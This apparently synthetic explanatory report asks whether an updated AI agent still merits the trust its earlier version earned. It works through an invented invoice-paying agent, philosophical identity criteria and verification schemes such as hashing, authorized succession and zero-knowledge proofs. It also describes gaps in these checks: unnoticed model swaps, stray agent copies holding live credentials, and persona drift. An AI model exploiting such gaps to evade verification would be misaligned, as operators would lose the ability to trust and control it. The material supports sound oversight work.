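# Component identity and behavioral equivalence: two tests of whether a changed AI agent is still the system that earned trust

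## A changed agent, its track record and the two tests of sameness

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps and calls other software along the way. It may read an email, look up a database record, decide what to do and then change a file or send money. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for describing banks' agents. They distinguish agents from chatbots on the ground that an agent's tool calls can change the state of the world.

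Operators tend to check an agent less after it has handled many tasks well. If someone then swaps the model, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool, the operators have to decide whether the earlier results still apply. They could use either of two tests. Under *component identity*, two versions are the same system only if their specified components are the same. Under *behavioral equivalence*, they are the same system if their behavior, here meaning their failures, differs by less than a stated amount.

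### What an agent consists of

The *configuration* of an agent is everything that makes up the running system:

- the model weights, which are the numbers that training produced and that determine how the language model responds;
- the serving software, which runs those weights on particular hardware;
- the instructions, a text that the operator writes and the model receives with each task;
- the tools, meaning the functions the model can call, such as a database query or a bank transfer;
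- the memory, which carries notes and records from one task to the next;
- the surrounding code, often called the harness, which passes text to the model, carries out its tool calls and enforces any approval steps.

Hsu and colleagues would also record a deployed agent's credentials, its hosting environment, its accountable owner and when the configuration was in force. Where several agents work together, they would record who may delegate what to whom. These details matter because a program with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same program with live credentials.

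Any of these parts can change the agent's behavior, and some of them change without anyone deciding to update them. Memory, for example, grows with use. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points to experimental systems whose agents refine their own prompts, skills and memory while they work. The agent's environment also changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists database migrations, new data formats and updated tool libraries among the changes a deployed agent encounters after testing.

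### Why a record earns independence

A *track record* is the log of tasks an agent has done, with successes and failures, under known conditions. The conditions matter because a log is only as reliable as the checking behind it. A thousand tasks with no known failures are much weaker evidence than a thousand successes if nobody really looked at the results. Hsu and colleagues grade agents by autonomy, from tools that only make suggestions up to systems that act without approval at the time. An agent that needs a person's consent for every material action sits in the middle of that scale. If the approval logs show people clicking "yes" by reflex, they grade the agent one step higher, as one that in effect runs the whole task itself.

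If people really check the agent's work, the log gives an estimate of how often the agent would go wrong if they stopped. Operators loosen supervision based on this estimate because review takes labor, and a long run of good results suggests that most of that labor achieves little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets a rule that operators should widen autonomy one type of action at a time, and only when measured rates of approval and modification justify it. Under this rule, an agent might be allowed to file documents unsupervised but still need a person to approve every refund.

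All of this assumes that past behavior predicts future behavior. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, trace the assumption through older research on reputation among software agents. One standard method, the Beta Reputation System, updates an estimate of trustworthiness after each interaction and assumes that the underlying behavior follows a fixed probability distribution. That simplification is tolerable for a person or a firm. But Hu and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a collection of changeable modules, and they conclude that reputation is structurally the wrong tool for governing such agents. Their argument is based on the architecture of agents, not on measurements taken before and after a change. It establishes that nothing guarantees continuity, but how much continuity survives a given update is an empirical question.

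*Inherited trust* is confidence in a changed agent based on the previous version's track record. An operator who updates an agent and leaves its permissions unchanged has granted it full inherited trust, whether or not anyone thought about it.

### How quickly the parts change

AI companies update their models often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, OpenAI replaced its September model with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from 9 to 18 November. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the year to 18 November. The pace may ease a little, as HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară* reports that Anthropic has moved the first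 stages of training its next model from November to January.

An operator can usually ignore a new release only for a while, because providers withdraw old models. OpenAI's published retirement schedule for developers sets 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, including the version dated 7 August 2025. An agent built on that version when it was released would have about sixteen months of records by then. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though preview models may get as little as two weeks, and some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. Under the same schedule, support ends on 30 November for a tool for building agents and a feature that stores reusable prompts, so some agents' instructions and surrounding code have to move too.

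Changing one part of an agent can also require changing another. TecAdmin notes that Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that force the model to use a particular tool, so an agent whose code relied on such requests needs new code when it switches to that model.

An operator also cannot assume that a newer model is better at everything the old one did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with less output text. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi found the new Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways. That is one user's impression, but measurements across model generations in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also show uneven improvement, with noticeable gains in safety and calibration (how well a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy) but little in consistency.

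### An agent that pays invoices

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a company has an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, checks it against the order, fills in a payment form and sends the money. Staff check every task against the invoice and the bank statement and log any failures. After 4,000 tasks the agent has 40 failures, and because of that record the company lets it release payments without a clerk's approval. Then the provider retires the agent's model. The company installs the successor and leaves the instructions, tools, memory and surrounding code unchanged. The updated version has now done 1,000 tasks, with 10 failures.

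| Kind of failure | Old version: failures in 4,000 tasks | Old rate | Updated version: failures in 1,000 tasks | Updated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting error | 30 | 0.75% | 2 | 0.20% |
| Wrong amount | 8 | 0.20% | 3 | 0.30% |
| Payment to the wrong account | 2 | 0.05% | 5 | 0.50% |
| All failures | 40 | 1.00% | 10 | 1.00% |

Both versions fail on 1.0% of tasks, but the old version sent one payment in 2,000 to the wrong account, while the updated version has sent one in 200.

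### Applying component identity

On a strict reading of component identity, the updated version is a different system because the model weights are a component and they have changed. The 4,000 tasks belong to the old system, which no longer runs, and the new system's record starts with the 1,000 tasks it has done itself. The company can reach this verdict without running any invoices through the new system. But it would have reached the same verdict if it had kept the old model and only corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions.

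The result of the component test depends largely on which components are specified. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define the lasting agent as a representation of its identity, its private memory and its "body", which includes code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the model, the software that runs it and the host machine as replaceable. In one trial, they moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its identity, memory, code version and past task numbers. By their definition, the invoice agent is the same agent after its update and keeps its history.

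So two people can apply component identity to the same update and disagree because they listed different components. Zhao and Zhao also say explicitly that their results do not establish behavioral equivalence. Their boundary determines which program may claim the name, the memory and the unfinished work, and is not meant to predict how often that program will pay the wrong supplier.

### Applying behavioral equivalence

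Here the company ignores the parts and compares results. If it compares only the overall failure rate, the two versions match, at 1.0% each. It could stop there and leave the agent's permissions in place.

Few finance departments would be happy with that. A clerk can fix a formatting error in a few minutes, but money sent to a stranger's account may never come back. Hsu and colleagues classify agents' actions by how reversible they are, with a draft for a person to review as fully reversible and the movement of funds as irreversible. They also set minimum safety conditions that an agent must meet however good its average performance is. We should therefore compare the two versions by their *failure distribution*, which is how often an agent fails, broken down by kind of failure, kind of task and severity. The two versions look quite different by kind of failure, since formatting errors have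 fallen by almost three quarters and misdirected payments have risen tenfold.

Two misdirected payments against five is little data. Whether it can support a firm conclusion is a statistical question, and so is the choice of equivalence margin, the stated amount within which a difference does not matter. The two versions may also have faced different work, a problem that more data of the same sort would not remove.

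Suppose that misdirected payments happen only with new suppliers, whose bank details are not yet on file, and that both versions misdirect exactly 1% of those payments. If new suppliers sent 200 of the old version's 4,000 invoices (5%), the old version would misdirect about 2 payments. If the company has since taken on many new suppliers, and they sent half of the updated version's 1,000 invoices, the updated version would misdirect about 5. These are the numbers in the table, and the tenfold rise in the error rate would come entirely from the change in the mix of invoices, because both versions handle each kind of supplier equally well.

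That mix of tasks and conditions, with their frequencies, is called the agent's *operational profile*. Hsu and colleagues use a neighboring idea, the "operational design domain", which they borrow from automated driving. It defines the context in which an agent is meant to work, including the use case, the data, the customers and the jurisdiction. An operational profile adds how often each kind of task occurs within that context. In the invoice example, both versions could stay within the same domain while their profiles differed.

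Breaking the log down by supplier type would show whether the mix of suppliers explains the difference. If the log does not record which suppliers were new, the company cannot tell from the table whether the agent got worse or its work got harder. The five misdirected payments are a problem either way, since the agent will keep dealing with the new suppliers.

### Three questions in one

The two tests disagree partly because they address different meanings of the question "Is it the same system?"

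One test of sameness is whether the updated agent is the very same thing as the old one, which philosophers call numerical identity. The old puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one at a time, is about this kind of identity. The test has practical uses for an agent, because someone has to know which program holds the company's credentials and which one is responsible for a half-finished payment run.

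Another question is how closely the two versions resemble each other, which is a matter of likeness, or qualitative identity. Either likeness or strict identity can easily hold without the other. Zhao and Zhao consider an agent whose files are copied to two servers. The copies match in every detail, including the identifier, but there are still two of them, each able to pay the same invoice. An agent can also keep its name, memory and unbroken history through an update and behave quite differently afterward.

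The question that the company actually needs to answer is about evidence: do the 4,000 old tasks still tell it anything about what the agent will do next? Shajari offers a compact way to put this. A piece of evidence counts toward an agent's present authority only if it is valid and also applicable to the current state of the agent and its surroundings, in symbols

$$\mathrm{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \mathrm{Applicable}(e,X_t),$$

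where $e$ is the evidence, $t$ the time and $X_t$ that current state. The invoice log can be entirely accurate, with every failure honestly recorded, and say little about the agent that now runs.

The answer to this question can be "no" even when the answer to the other two is "yes". Shajari's example is a trading agent that its operators tested under ordinary market conditions. When a severe disruption hits the market, the agent has the same model, tools and credentials as the day before, so it is the same thing and exactly alike, but its test results no longer justify letting it trade alone. Old evidence can also remain useful after a component changes. Suppose the invoice company had kept its model and replaced only the tool that lays out payment forms. Under a strict test of component identity, the result would be a different system. But if the new tool cannot change the amount or the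 account number, the old counts of wrong amounts and misdirected payments remain good evidence, and only the count of 30 formatting errors no longer helps predict future errors.

That case also suggests that the evidence question, unlike strict identity, can be answered partially, and differently for each kind of failure. Shajari's formula requires evidence to be applicable but leaves each field of use to work out when it is. Two proposed ways to decide this are component identity, which compares what the agent is made of, and behavioral equivalence, which compares how it fails.

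## When a thing with replaced parts is still the same thing

The puzzle about replaced parts is much older than software. In his *Life of Theseus*, the Greek biographer Plutarch describes the thirty-oared ship in which the hero Theseus returned from Crete. The Athenians preserved it for generations by replacing its planks as they rotted. Plutarch reports that the ship became a standard example among philosophers, who disagreed about whether it was still the same ship.

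Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in *De Corpore* (1655). Suppose someone had kept every discarded plank and put them all back together in their original order. Two ships would then have a claim to be the ship of Theseus, one with an unbroken history in the harbor and one with all the original wood. They cannot both be that ship, because there was only one. Hobbes thought the answer depends on what we use the name for. He took "ship" to mean matter in a certain shape, so a ship with some new planks is partly the same ship and partly not, and once every original plank has been replaced it is a different ship.

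### Four cases for agents

Both versions of the puzzle apply to the invoice agent. After replacing the model, the company rewrites the instructions, then replaces the tools, the surrounding code and the memory, one at a time, until none of the original configuration is left. The agent keeps its name and runs every day throughout the changes.

Meanwhile a subsidiary obtains the retired weights, installs them with saved copies of the original instructions, tools, code and memory, and gives this agent a new name. The agent that kept the old name now has none of the old parts.

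Software also raises two cases that ships do not. The company could run a thousand exact copies of its agent at once, all equally close to the original. A rival firm could also sell an agent with a different model and different code that happens to have the same failure distribution as the company's old one.

Philosophers have based sameness on a thing's parts, on its history, or on its function and the way it works. Writers on AI have added trustworthiness and authorization. If we ask in each case whether this is the agent that earned the record, the answer depends on which of these we choose:

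| Basis of sameness | All parts replaced in turn | Old parts under a new name | A thousand exact copies | Rival with the same failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | No, from the first change | Yes, if copied files count as the same parts | Yes, if copied files count as the same parts | No |
| History | Yes | Disputed | Each has an equal claim | No |
| Function and operating principle | Yes, while both stay the same | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it works on the same principle |
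| Trustworthiness | Yes, if commitments and level match | Yes, if commitments and level match | Yes, until their performance differs | Yes, if commitments and level match |
| Authorized succession | Yes, if someone with authority approved each change | No | One at most | No |

### Sameness of parts

*Mereological essentialism* is the view that a thing has its parts necessarily, so an object that loses or gains a part is no longer the same object. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm defended it in the 1970s. If a table could survive the replacement of any part, we could swap its parts bit by bit until it looked like a chair, and we could not say when the table ceased to exist. Chisholm avoids this problem by denying that the table survives even the first swap. The obvious objection is that a car with a new tire would then be a new car. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics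 of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, rejects the view as too strict to be useful, because under it only things that never change physically could persist.

Strict component identity applies much the same view to software, but files can be copied without loss, whereas two ships can't be built out of the same planks. If "the same component" means a file with the same content, all thousand copies of the agent have the same components. If it means the same stored object on the same disk, the agent becomes a new one whenever the company moves it to another server. In practice, engineers compare content, usually through short fingerprints called hashes, so component identity tests whether parts are exactly alike and can't distinguish one agent from its copies.

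A match between components is evidence about reliability because the components produce the behavior. If the subsidiary has installed everything correctly and sends its agent the same sort of invoices, the results from the 4,000 old tasks are good evidence of how well that agent will do. A mismatch is much weaker evidence, since even correcting a spelling mistake causes one.

### Unbroken history

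Kurt Lewin introduced the idea of *genidentity* in 1922. He treated an object as a series of phases that belong together because each developed from the one before, however little they resemble each other. David Wiggins's criterion for artifacts, as Ferrario summarizes it, requires that a continuous material path connect the earlier artifact to the later one and that both have the same function.

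The repaired ship of Theseus easily meets Wiggins's conditions. It is less clear whether Hobbes's rebuilt ship does, because it spent years as a heap of timber that could not sail, and a ship's path may not be able to run through such a heap. Lewin's definition, taken literally, may even fit the rebuilt ship better. He called two objects partly genidentical if some part of the later one was present in the earlier one. Once the last old plank has been replaced, the repaired ship has no parts from the original, and the rebuilt ship is made entirely of them.

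Copies cause a different problem. Each of the thousand agents has an unbroken history back to the original, so each has an equal claim to be it. But identity is transitive, so if copy 1 and copy 2 are both the original, they are the same agent. They cannot be the same agent if copy 1 has just paid an invoice and copy 2 has not, because one thing cannot both have and lack the same property. Philosophers call this principle Leibniz's Law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* treats it as fundamental to identity. Anyone who judges identity by history therefore needs another rule to choose one copy, or must accept that none is the original.

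A shared history is evidence of reliability only if the changes along the way preserved whatever made the agent reliable. Replacing the invoice agent's model did not break its history, but the rate of misdirected payments in the log rose tenfold afterward. The rival's agent shares no history with the old agent, yet a company that sent it the same invoices could expect about as many misdirected payments as before.

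### Sameness of function and operating principle

In 2009, the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas proposed an account called *function+*, in which two artifacts belong to the same kind if they have the same function. Within that kind, they are the same if they also share an operational principle and a normal configuration. The operational principle is the set of rules by which the parts work together to achieve the purpose. The normal configuration is the arrangement of parts that engineers generally regard as the best way to put that principle into practice. Ferrario gives the example of airplanes and rockets, which are both made to fly but work on such different principles that they cannot count as the same artifact.

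Under function+, both of Hobbes's ships can be the same as the original, since all three sail the same way and the material makes no difference. This is more like saying that two people drive the same car because they own the same model. This kind of sameness does not help a company identify which of its thousand agents was halfway through a payment.

Some AI agents have described themselves in a similar way. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that the Ship of Theseus appears in 858 posts and comments in a collection from Moltbook, a site where AI agents post. In one, an agent called S1nth says its "self" lies in consistently performing a function, not in its components.

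"Consistent" matters a great deal in that formula, and function+ does not ensure consistency. We can know what an agent is for and on what principle it works without knowing how often it fails. The old and updated invoice agents do the same job in the same way, so they could count as the same artifact no matter how many payments the updated one misdirects.

### Ferrario's criterion for AI systems

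Ferrario starts from function+ but argues that it does not fit AI systems as it stands. What counts as correct functioning for a medical AI or a spam filter depends on the norms of the place that uses it, so no single operational principle covers them all. Most AI systems also lack a standard configuration, because engineers can meet the same requirement with many different models. He therefore puts trustworthiness in the place of the operational principle, and describes each system by three things:

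- its *techno-function*, which is what its designers built it to do, in a form such as "predict X using Y";
- its *trustworthiness profile*, the set of commitments it has to keep, such as accuracy above 90%, or a false positive rate of at most 7.5% across demographic groups;
- its *trustworthiness level*, a number $\tau_x(t)$, never negative, that sums up how well system $x$ keeps those commitments at time $t$.

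Write $\varphi$ for the kind of system that has a given techno-function and $P_x(t)$ for the profile of $x$ at time $t$. A system at $t_1$ is the same as at $t_2$ if and only if all three match:

$$x(t_1) =_\varphi x(t_2) \iff x(t_1), x(t_2) \in \varphi,\quad P_x(t_1) = P_x(t_2),\quad \tau_x(t_1) = \tau_x(t_2).$$

The same conditions apply to two systems $x$ and $y$ at one moment, with $y(t)$ replacing the later stage of $x$. The definition assumes that both systems went into service at the same time and that one scale applies to both. The first assumption would exclude the subsidiary's agent merely because of its start date.

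The person applying the criterion can define the techno-function as broadly or as narrowly as they like. Defining it as "pay supplier invoices" puts the rival's agent in the same kind as the company's. Adding "using this particular model" excludes the rival's agent, but it also excludes the updated agent.

A change of profile is enough to make a system a different one, even if its accuracy stays stable. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. The provider insists that it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario's criterion supports the clinicians, because the new fairness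 constraints and explanations changed the system's profile, unless the original commitments already provided for such changes.

### Working the toy function

To show how a trustworthiness level might work, Ferrario invents a system with a single commitment, to keep accuracy above 90%, and scores it as follows:

$$\tau_x(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if accuracy}(t) \ge 0.9,\\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.7 \le \text{accuracy}(t) < 0.9,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

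Suppose the system starts at 96% accuracy and drifts down to 91%. Its level is 1 throughout, so it is still the same system. When accuracy falls another two points, to 89%, the level drops to 0.5 and the original system ceases to exist. If accuracy then falls eighteen more points, to 71%, the level stays at 0.5, so the system at 71% is the same as the one at 89%.

In an appendix, Ferrario rejects the seemingly more natural rule of counting two systems as the same when their levels are close, because closeness is not transitive. If a gap of up to two points counts as no difference, a system with 93% accuracy is the same as one with 91.5%, which is the same as one with 90%, but the first and last are three points apart. Small differences can add up in this way over several updates. Requiring levels to be exactly equal avoids this problem, but then even a small change in accuracy makes a system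 count as different if it crosses 90% or 70%. That is a sensible tradeoff for defining identity, which has to be transitive. A company deciding how closely to watch its agent doesn't need transitivity, and a rule that treats an eighteen-point fall within a level as no change is bad for that purpose.

The toy function gives a worse result for the invoice agent. Both versions complete 99% of tasks without failure, so both have level 1 and count as the same system, despite the misdirected payments.

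The company could keep the accuracy commitment in the profile and add two more: formatting errors on at most 0.5% of tasks, and payments to the wrong account on at most 0.1%. Each version would then break only one of the three commitments. The old version makes formatting errors on 0.75% of tasks, and the updated version sends payments to the wrong account on 0.50%. If the level is the share of commitments kept, both versions score two thirds and again count as the same system. Scoring each version by its worst result does not distinguish them either, because both score 0.

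The company lost the information that separates the two versions when it combined that information into a total. Ferrario leaves the form of $\tau$ open, so the company could give misdirected payments much more weight than formatting errors, or compare the commitments one by one instead of totaling them. Either change would bring the criterion closer to a comparison of failure distributions.

### Different builds, same system

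In one of Ferrario's examples, two machines start sorting parcels onto tracks in a warehouse on the same day. They use different deep learning models and cost different amounts to design and maintain, and one may be more accurate and the other safer. Ferrario accepts the surprising result that they are identical as sorting robots if their overall trustworthiness levels are equal, though he remarks that the warehouse's management finds this hard to accept.

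The managers have a point if they want to use one machine's record to predict the other's behavior. Comparing the machines' levels requires measuring both machines first, so the finding that the levels are identical only summarizes those measurements. Because the machines work differently inside, equal levels in this warehouse are weak evidence that the levels would stay equal if the parcels changed. Likewise, the rival's invoice agent has the same failure rates as the old agent on the invoices both have handled, but their rates could differ on a new kind of invoice.

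Exact copies start with the same components, so evidence about one is evidence about all of them, but only while they stay alike. Ferrario describes two copies of a tool for finding small bone fractures in X-ray images, sold to two hospitals. One hospital retrains its copy often on varied, carefully chosen data, and the other retrains rarely and with little checking. After a while the copies perform differently and are no longer identical. A thousand copies of an invoice agent could diverge even without retraining, because each would store information about different suppliers in its memory.

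### Improvement as the end of a system

Suppose the toy system has slipped to 85% accuracy and its engineers bring it up to 93%. Its level rises from 0.5 to 1, so under the criterion it is now a different system. An operator would rarely agree, because a company wants to know whether an updated agent is worse than the old one and has no reason to discard a good record just because the agent improved.

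Ferrario gives the example of a fitness app whose trustworthiness level declines because a bug gives some users worse workout suggestions. The engineers replace the model with a more advanced one, keep the same commitments and restore the app's earlier level of trustworthiness. The marketing team wants to sell the result as a brand-new product at a higher price. Ferrario thinks it is metaphysically a new product, because the old system did not persist.

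The formula alone does not support this verdict. The healthy app before the bug and the repaired app afterward have the same function, profile and level, so by the formula they should be the same system. Ferrario gets his result by also requiring that a continuous path of correct functioning connect the two moments, and the bug broke that path. He mentions this requirement in his commentary and takes it from Wiggins.

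### Systems that go in and out of existence

Ferrario denies that a system repeatedly stops existing and comes back as its performance varies, even if it ends whenever its level drops. First, people can define the level so that small variations do not affect it, as in the toy function, where anything from 90% to 100% counts as 1. Second, a real drop is like taking a watch apart. The gears on the table are not a watch, and reassembling them makes a different watch from the old parts. Similarly, a retrained system may share only its physical make-up with the original.

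The first reply works well in the middle of a band but badly near its edge. If the edge is at 90%, a system with a true accuracy of 90.5% would score below it by chance in more than a quarter of 1,000-task tests. Its operators would repeatedly record that one system had ended and another had begun, even though the system hadn't changed.

The comparison with the watch replaces a single system that goes out of existence and returns with a succession of different systems. Philosophers have long disputed whether something can cease to exist and then return. Hobbes's contemporary Thomas White held that nothing can, and Hobbes used the Ship of Theseus to argue that some things can. Most people would probably agree with Hobbes about a watch that is taken apart for cleaning and put back together.

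How the engineers restored the level matters more to an operator than who is right about the watch. If they fixed one faulty line of code and kept the model, the results from before the fault are probably still good evidence, but if they replaced the model, perhaps very little of the old record applies. Under Ferrario's criterion, both repairs produce a new system, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

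A change in its surroundings can also make a system stop being the same system, even if none of its components change. For example, an influx of new suppliers could lower the invoice agent's level. This is a strange claim about identity, but a rather good description of when to stop relying on a record.

### Authorized continuity

Several proposals from 2026 address the more practical question of which running program is entitled to an agent's memory, credentials and unfinished tasks. Zhao and Zhao treat the model as replaceable and don't require everything else in the agent to stay fixed. When an agent simply moves to a new model or server, its identity record and code version stay the same, but its memory may grow as long as the new memory traceably continues the old. Any other change needs separate approval.

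They also set out how to move an agent safely. The operator stops the old program from taking new work and withdraws its authority to act, then saves its state, checks the saved copy, installs it in the new setting, and lets the new program start only after further checks. Withdrawing the old program's authority means that at most one of the thousand copies may carry on as the sole successor, even though all of them may have the same memory and give the same answer when asked who they are. The operator can declare the others replicas or descendants. This limit holds only among programs that follow the rules. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that they don't protect against a stray copy with its own working credentials, which could still pay an invoice a second time.

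He and Yu (2026) build a stricter version of the same idea, the Continuity Kernel, in *Beyond Memory*. They define continuity as an unbroken, authorized line of accepted states. Models and tools can propose a change to the agent's stored state, but only a separate control program can accept it, and each accepted state has at most one accepted successor. He and Yu checked a simplified model of the protocol across about 2.8 million possible states and found no violation. They say the guarantee covers stored state, not behavioral identity. The kernel does not control the model weights, so the operator would have to add a separate mechanism for them.

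*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) explains why similarity alone can never settle who an agent's successor is. Suppose two people make competing claims to continue an agent, and both present exactly the same memory, beliefs and commitments. One person has the authority to continue the agent, while the agent's rules exclude the other. A test that examines only the resulting state receives the same input in both cases, so it must accept both, reject both, or, if it is randomized, accept each with the same probability. Telling the claims apart requires separate evidence of authorization. The paper extends this argument to behavior. A program can pass a behavioral test of identity even when the claim that it is the authorized successor is invalid. Comparing the failure rates of two matching agents therefore cannot show which one has the right to use the company's bank account.

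He and Yu's Cognitive Continuity Test takes the old state, the new state and a signed record of the change. It checks, among other things, that someone with authority approved every change, that the changes really produce the new state, and that new beliefs have evidence behind them. The result is "valid" or "invalid", or "indeterminate" if required evidence is missing. The test gave the expected answer on all 576 artificial cases. A simple comparison of the text of the two states accepted 60% of the invalid changes, and a check of ancestry alone accepted 80%. The perfect score mostly shows that the program follows its specification, because He and Yu generated the cases and their correct answers from the same rules. Some cases represented a change of model, but only as a new entry in a record, without running any language model.

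These proposals give a clear answer to Hobbes's question. The agent that kept its authorized history is the old agent, and the subsidiary's agent is at most a descendant, even though it has all the old parts. That answer is right for deciding which agent may finish a payment run, but it is nearly backwards for predicting failures, because the subsidiary's agent has the model that produced the record.

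Zhao and Zhao moved an agent from OpenAI's Codex to a second system called Muse and back in five ordinary trials, all of which succeeded at the first attempt. The tasks were simple sums on a three-entry ledger, done under an operator's supervision, and Zhao and Zhao state that they did not estimate statistical reliability. He and Yu acknowledge that keeping an agent's stored state unchanged does not guarantee the same responses after a change of model.

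There is some evidence of a gap between stored identity and behavior, even for behavior much more closely tied to identity than paying invoices. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave agents invented identities, each with a named "parent" from which it descended. The agents named the parent in all 48 answers when asked for it directly, but in only 1 of 48 when asked to describe in four sentences who they were and where they came from. The stored fact was available every time, but whether it affected the answer depended heavily on how the request was worded. In a smaller follow-up with eight identities, more explicit wording raised the number of answers containing three key identity details from none to seven.

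*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a failure in a working system. Agents resumed a conversation that looked normal, but they identified themselves as the underlying model's default assistant instead of the persona their operator had given them. Users had little reason to suspect a change because the visible conversation was continuous. The model and the conversation it received were the same, and the difference probably lay in hidden state within the surrounding software, which a list of the agent's components could easily have left out. The study covers one model family and one software setup, and it is unclear how common the problem is elsewhere.

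## Checking that an agent's components are unchanged

To apply the component identity test, a company has to decide which parts of its agent count as components and then show that none of them has changed. The second step is easy if the company runs every part itself, but harder if an outsider wants proof or the language model runs on another firm's servers.

### Listing, hashing and comparing

The invoice company would first list the files that make up its agent: the instructions, the surrounding code, the tool definitions and, if it hosts the model itself, the weights. It would then run each file through a hash function to get a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint for a file of any size. Changing one comma in the instructions gives a completely different fingerprint. Two different files could in principle share a fingerprint, but nobody has found such a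 pair for SHA-256.

The company registers the fingerprints by storing them somewhere the agent cannot alter. Each time the agent starts, a small program computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the registered ones. If they all match, the agent starts work with its usual permissions. Otherwise it stays off until someone has looked into the difference. The check takes little computation because the computer reads each file only once and the agent doesn't have to process any invoices. Keeping a separate fingerprint for each file, rather than one for the whole package, also shows which part changed.

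A check at startup misses anything that changes while the agent is running. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, would therefore also have the agent produce evidence at intervals during normal work, and a stronger proof of a particular interaction if someone disputes it. They link successive versions in a chain as well. If $C^{(v)}$ is the fingerprint of version $v$, the next one is

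$$C^{(v+1)} = H\left(C^{(v)} \,\|\, \Delta^{(v+1)} \,\|\, \sigma^{(v+1)}\right),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\Delta$ is a fingerprint of the update, $\sigma$ is the operator's signature and $\|$ means joining items end to end. Nobody can remove or reorder an update later without changing every fingerprint that follows it. If the task log also notes the version number, anyone can work out which version did which tasks. Whether the old tasks still count after an update is a separate question.

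### Proving which program ran

Suppose a supplier wants to check that it is dealing with the registered version of the company's agent. The agent could sign its messages with a secret key, but *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a signature shows who holds the key, not what code is running. A thief with the key could sign messages from a different program. Sending the registered fingerprint doesn't help either, because any program can send a copy of it.

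Binding Agent ID, the system they propose, relies on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it. The agent's program runs inside special software that produces a proof along with the program's output. For a program $P$ with public input $x_{pub}$, private input $x_{prv}$ and output $y$, the proof establishes that

$$P(x_{pub}, x_{prv}) = y \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Commit}(P) = C_P,$$

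where $C_P$ is the program's fingerprint. The company registers $C_P$ in advance on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly rewrite. An altered program has a different fingerprint, so it cannot produce a valid proof under the registered identity. Each proof also includes a check of the one before it, which prevents anyone from leaving out or reordering a step, such as a payment approval.

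Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on an ordinary Apple M1 computer. The first turn of a task took 17 milliseconds to run and 40 seconds to prove, while checking the proof took 43 milliseconds. If each invoice needed three such turns, proving 1,000 invoices one after another would take about 32 hours. The proofs grew by about 250 kilobytes with each step, although the paper's appendix describes their size as constant.

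In a later prototype, Zhang and colleagues chained up to 32 steps, and the final proof still took only 39 to 48 seconds to produce and about 70 milliseconds to check. Proving time depended much more on the amount of data. When they increased the data in the last step from 1 to 16 kilobytes, which is usually still far smaller than a scanned invoice, proving time rose from about 50 seconds to about three minutes.

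The most important limitation is that the proof doesn't cover the language model. In Binding Agent ID, the agent queries a model on a remote server, so the model is not part of the program $P$. The system adds a proof that each reply came from a particular server, such as OpenAI's, over an encrypted connection. This rules out forged replies, but if the provider switched to a different model at the same address, every proof would still be valid.

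Extending the proof to the model is currently far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. The model in that case has seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take about six days.

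### Binding code to a developer, an operator and a setting

A program's fingerprint doesn't identify its developer, its operator or where it runs. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an identity card that ties an agent to its developer, code package, operator and operational context, which includes the customer account, region and type of deployment. Before signing the card, a central registry verifies the developer's signing key, checks the hash of the code and confirms the operator's identity through a login service. The card also sets the widest permissions the agent may ever have. If the operator replaces the agent's secret key, the agent keeps its identity because the registry issues a new card with the same four entries.

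Recording the context helps anyone who relies on a track record, because results from a test environment may not carry over to live payments. Zou and colleagues also argue that an intruder in the operator's systems could not pass off different code as the developer's, since each entry has its own signature. But the registry compares the code's hash when it issues the card, so something on the operator's machine still has to ensure that the same code is running a month later. InterSAGE is so far a design without test results, as Zou and colleagues leave the implementation, speed measurements and simulated attacks to a later paper.

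InterSAGE gives tools their own signed credentials, each with a fingerprint of the tool's interface, meaning the format of its requests and replies. The fingerprint doesn't cover the code that the tool's provider runs. A bank could change how its payment service handles an incomplete account number without changing the fingerprint, as long as the format stayed the same.

### Checking a hosted model by its output

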